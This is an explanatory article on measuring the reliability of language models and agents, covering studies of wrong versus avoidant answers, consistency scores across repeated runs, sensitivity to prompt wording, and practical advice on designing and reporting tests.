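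Zhou and colleagues classified the responses as right, wrong or avoidant. An avoidant response gives no answer, either because the model declines or because its text doesn't address the question. Larger and more heavily tuned models were right more often and less sensitive to wording, but they also avoided fewer questions, and they gave wrong answers to many of the questions that smaller, less tuned models had avoided.

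Suppose an older model gives 40 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 non-answers to 100 questions, while a newer one gives 65, 30 and 5. The newer model is much more accurate, but its user has ten more wrong answers to catch. Wrong answers make up a third of the older model's failures and 86% of the newer model's.

Participants who judged the models' outputs also often accepted wrong answers as right, including answers to questions they could tell were difficult. On most tasks, the models made mistakes even at the lowest levels of difficulty. Only easy additions and many anagrams had both few model errors and few mistakes by the people checking the answers.

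This argument has two weaknesses. Much of the older models' avoidance was text that failed to answer rather than a sensible decision to decline, so losing it did not make the models less cautious. The models tested also date from 2020 to 2023, and none used long written reasoning. Still, the concern about unmarked errors applies to current models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, responses expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases where an Anthropic model failed a question, compared with 14% for Google and 7% for OpenAI. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often correct answers also expressed doubt, so these figures don't show whether doubt is a useful warning.

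### Consistency without accuracy in agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure consistency separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models as agents on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service, repeating each task five times. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of the runs, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five scores 1, while one that succeeds on four scores 0.36 and one that succeeds on three scores 0.04.

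Consistency was low or modest for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more. Smaller models may also have failed the hardest tasks every time, which counts as perfect consistency under this formula, as it does under ProSA's.

Like most of the other measures, this one depends partly on accuracy. An agent with an average success rate of *a* can't score below (2*a* − 1)². An agent that succeeds 90% of the time must score at least 0.64, while one that succeeds half the time can score as low as 0.

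Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data that the agents' tools returned, and made some tools fail. Most agents handled the failures and format changes well, but agents varied widely in their sensitivity to rewording. Over two years of model releases, the combined reliability score rose only slightly, while accuracy improved a good deal. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the trend may have changed since.

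### How to test a model

A tester should vary the format and wording of each question and also repeat every prompt. With 200 questions, four formats, three wordings and five runs, this takes 12,000 responses. The repeated runs show how much of the disagreement between prompts would have occurred even if the prompt had stayed the same.

Repeated testing matters even when a model looks perfect. *Beyond accuracy* ran 12 models three times each on an automated medical assessment task. Several made no errors on the runs they completed but failed completely on at least one other run. The study also cites a re-evaluation in which 83% of single-run rankings ordered at least one pair of models differently from the majority over three runs.

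A short series of successes gives little information about rare failures. If a model fails a question 17% of the time, it will still get 16 out of 16 independent tries right about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 successes in a row. For most uses, it is more practical to spread the runs over many questions and estimate an overall failure rate.

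Testers can't reliably predict which phrasing of a request a model will do worst on. Cao and colleagues found that the three Llama 2 models did worst on the same phrasing for only 2% of requests. Chance alone would produce about 0.8%, since each request had 11 phrasings. They also couldn't predict the worst phrasing well from how probable each phrasing was under the model or from the model's internal representations.

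A report should give the average accuracy, the score under the worst prompt, the share of questions answered correctly under every prompt and run, and the share answered the same way every time. It should also state the number of prompts and runs. The worst score may be low partly by chance, so the tester should run that prompt again on new questions to measure the real drop. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that rankings of agents can also change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

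Which figure matters most depends on how people will use the model. A developer who controls the template can choose a good one and focus on variation between runs. If users write their own questions, performance on the worst wording matters more. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without review. An assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be useful if a person checks its work, but the same failure rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds.

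Repeating or rewording a question can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. To find such errors, the tester needs to check the model's answers against another source, such as a document, a calculation or an expert.
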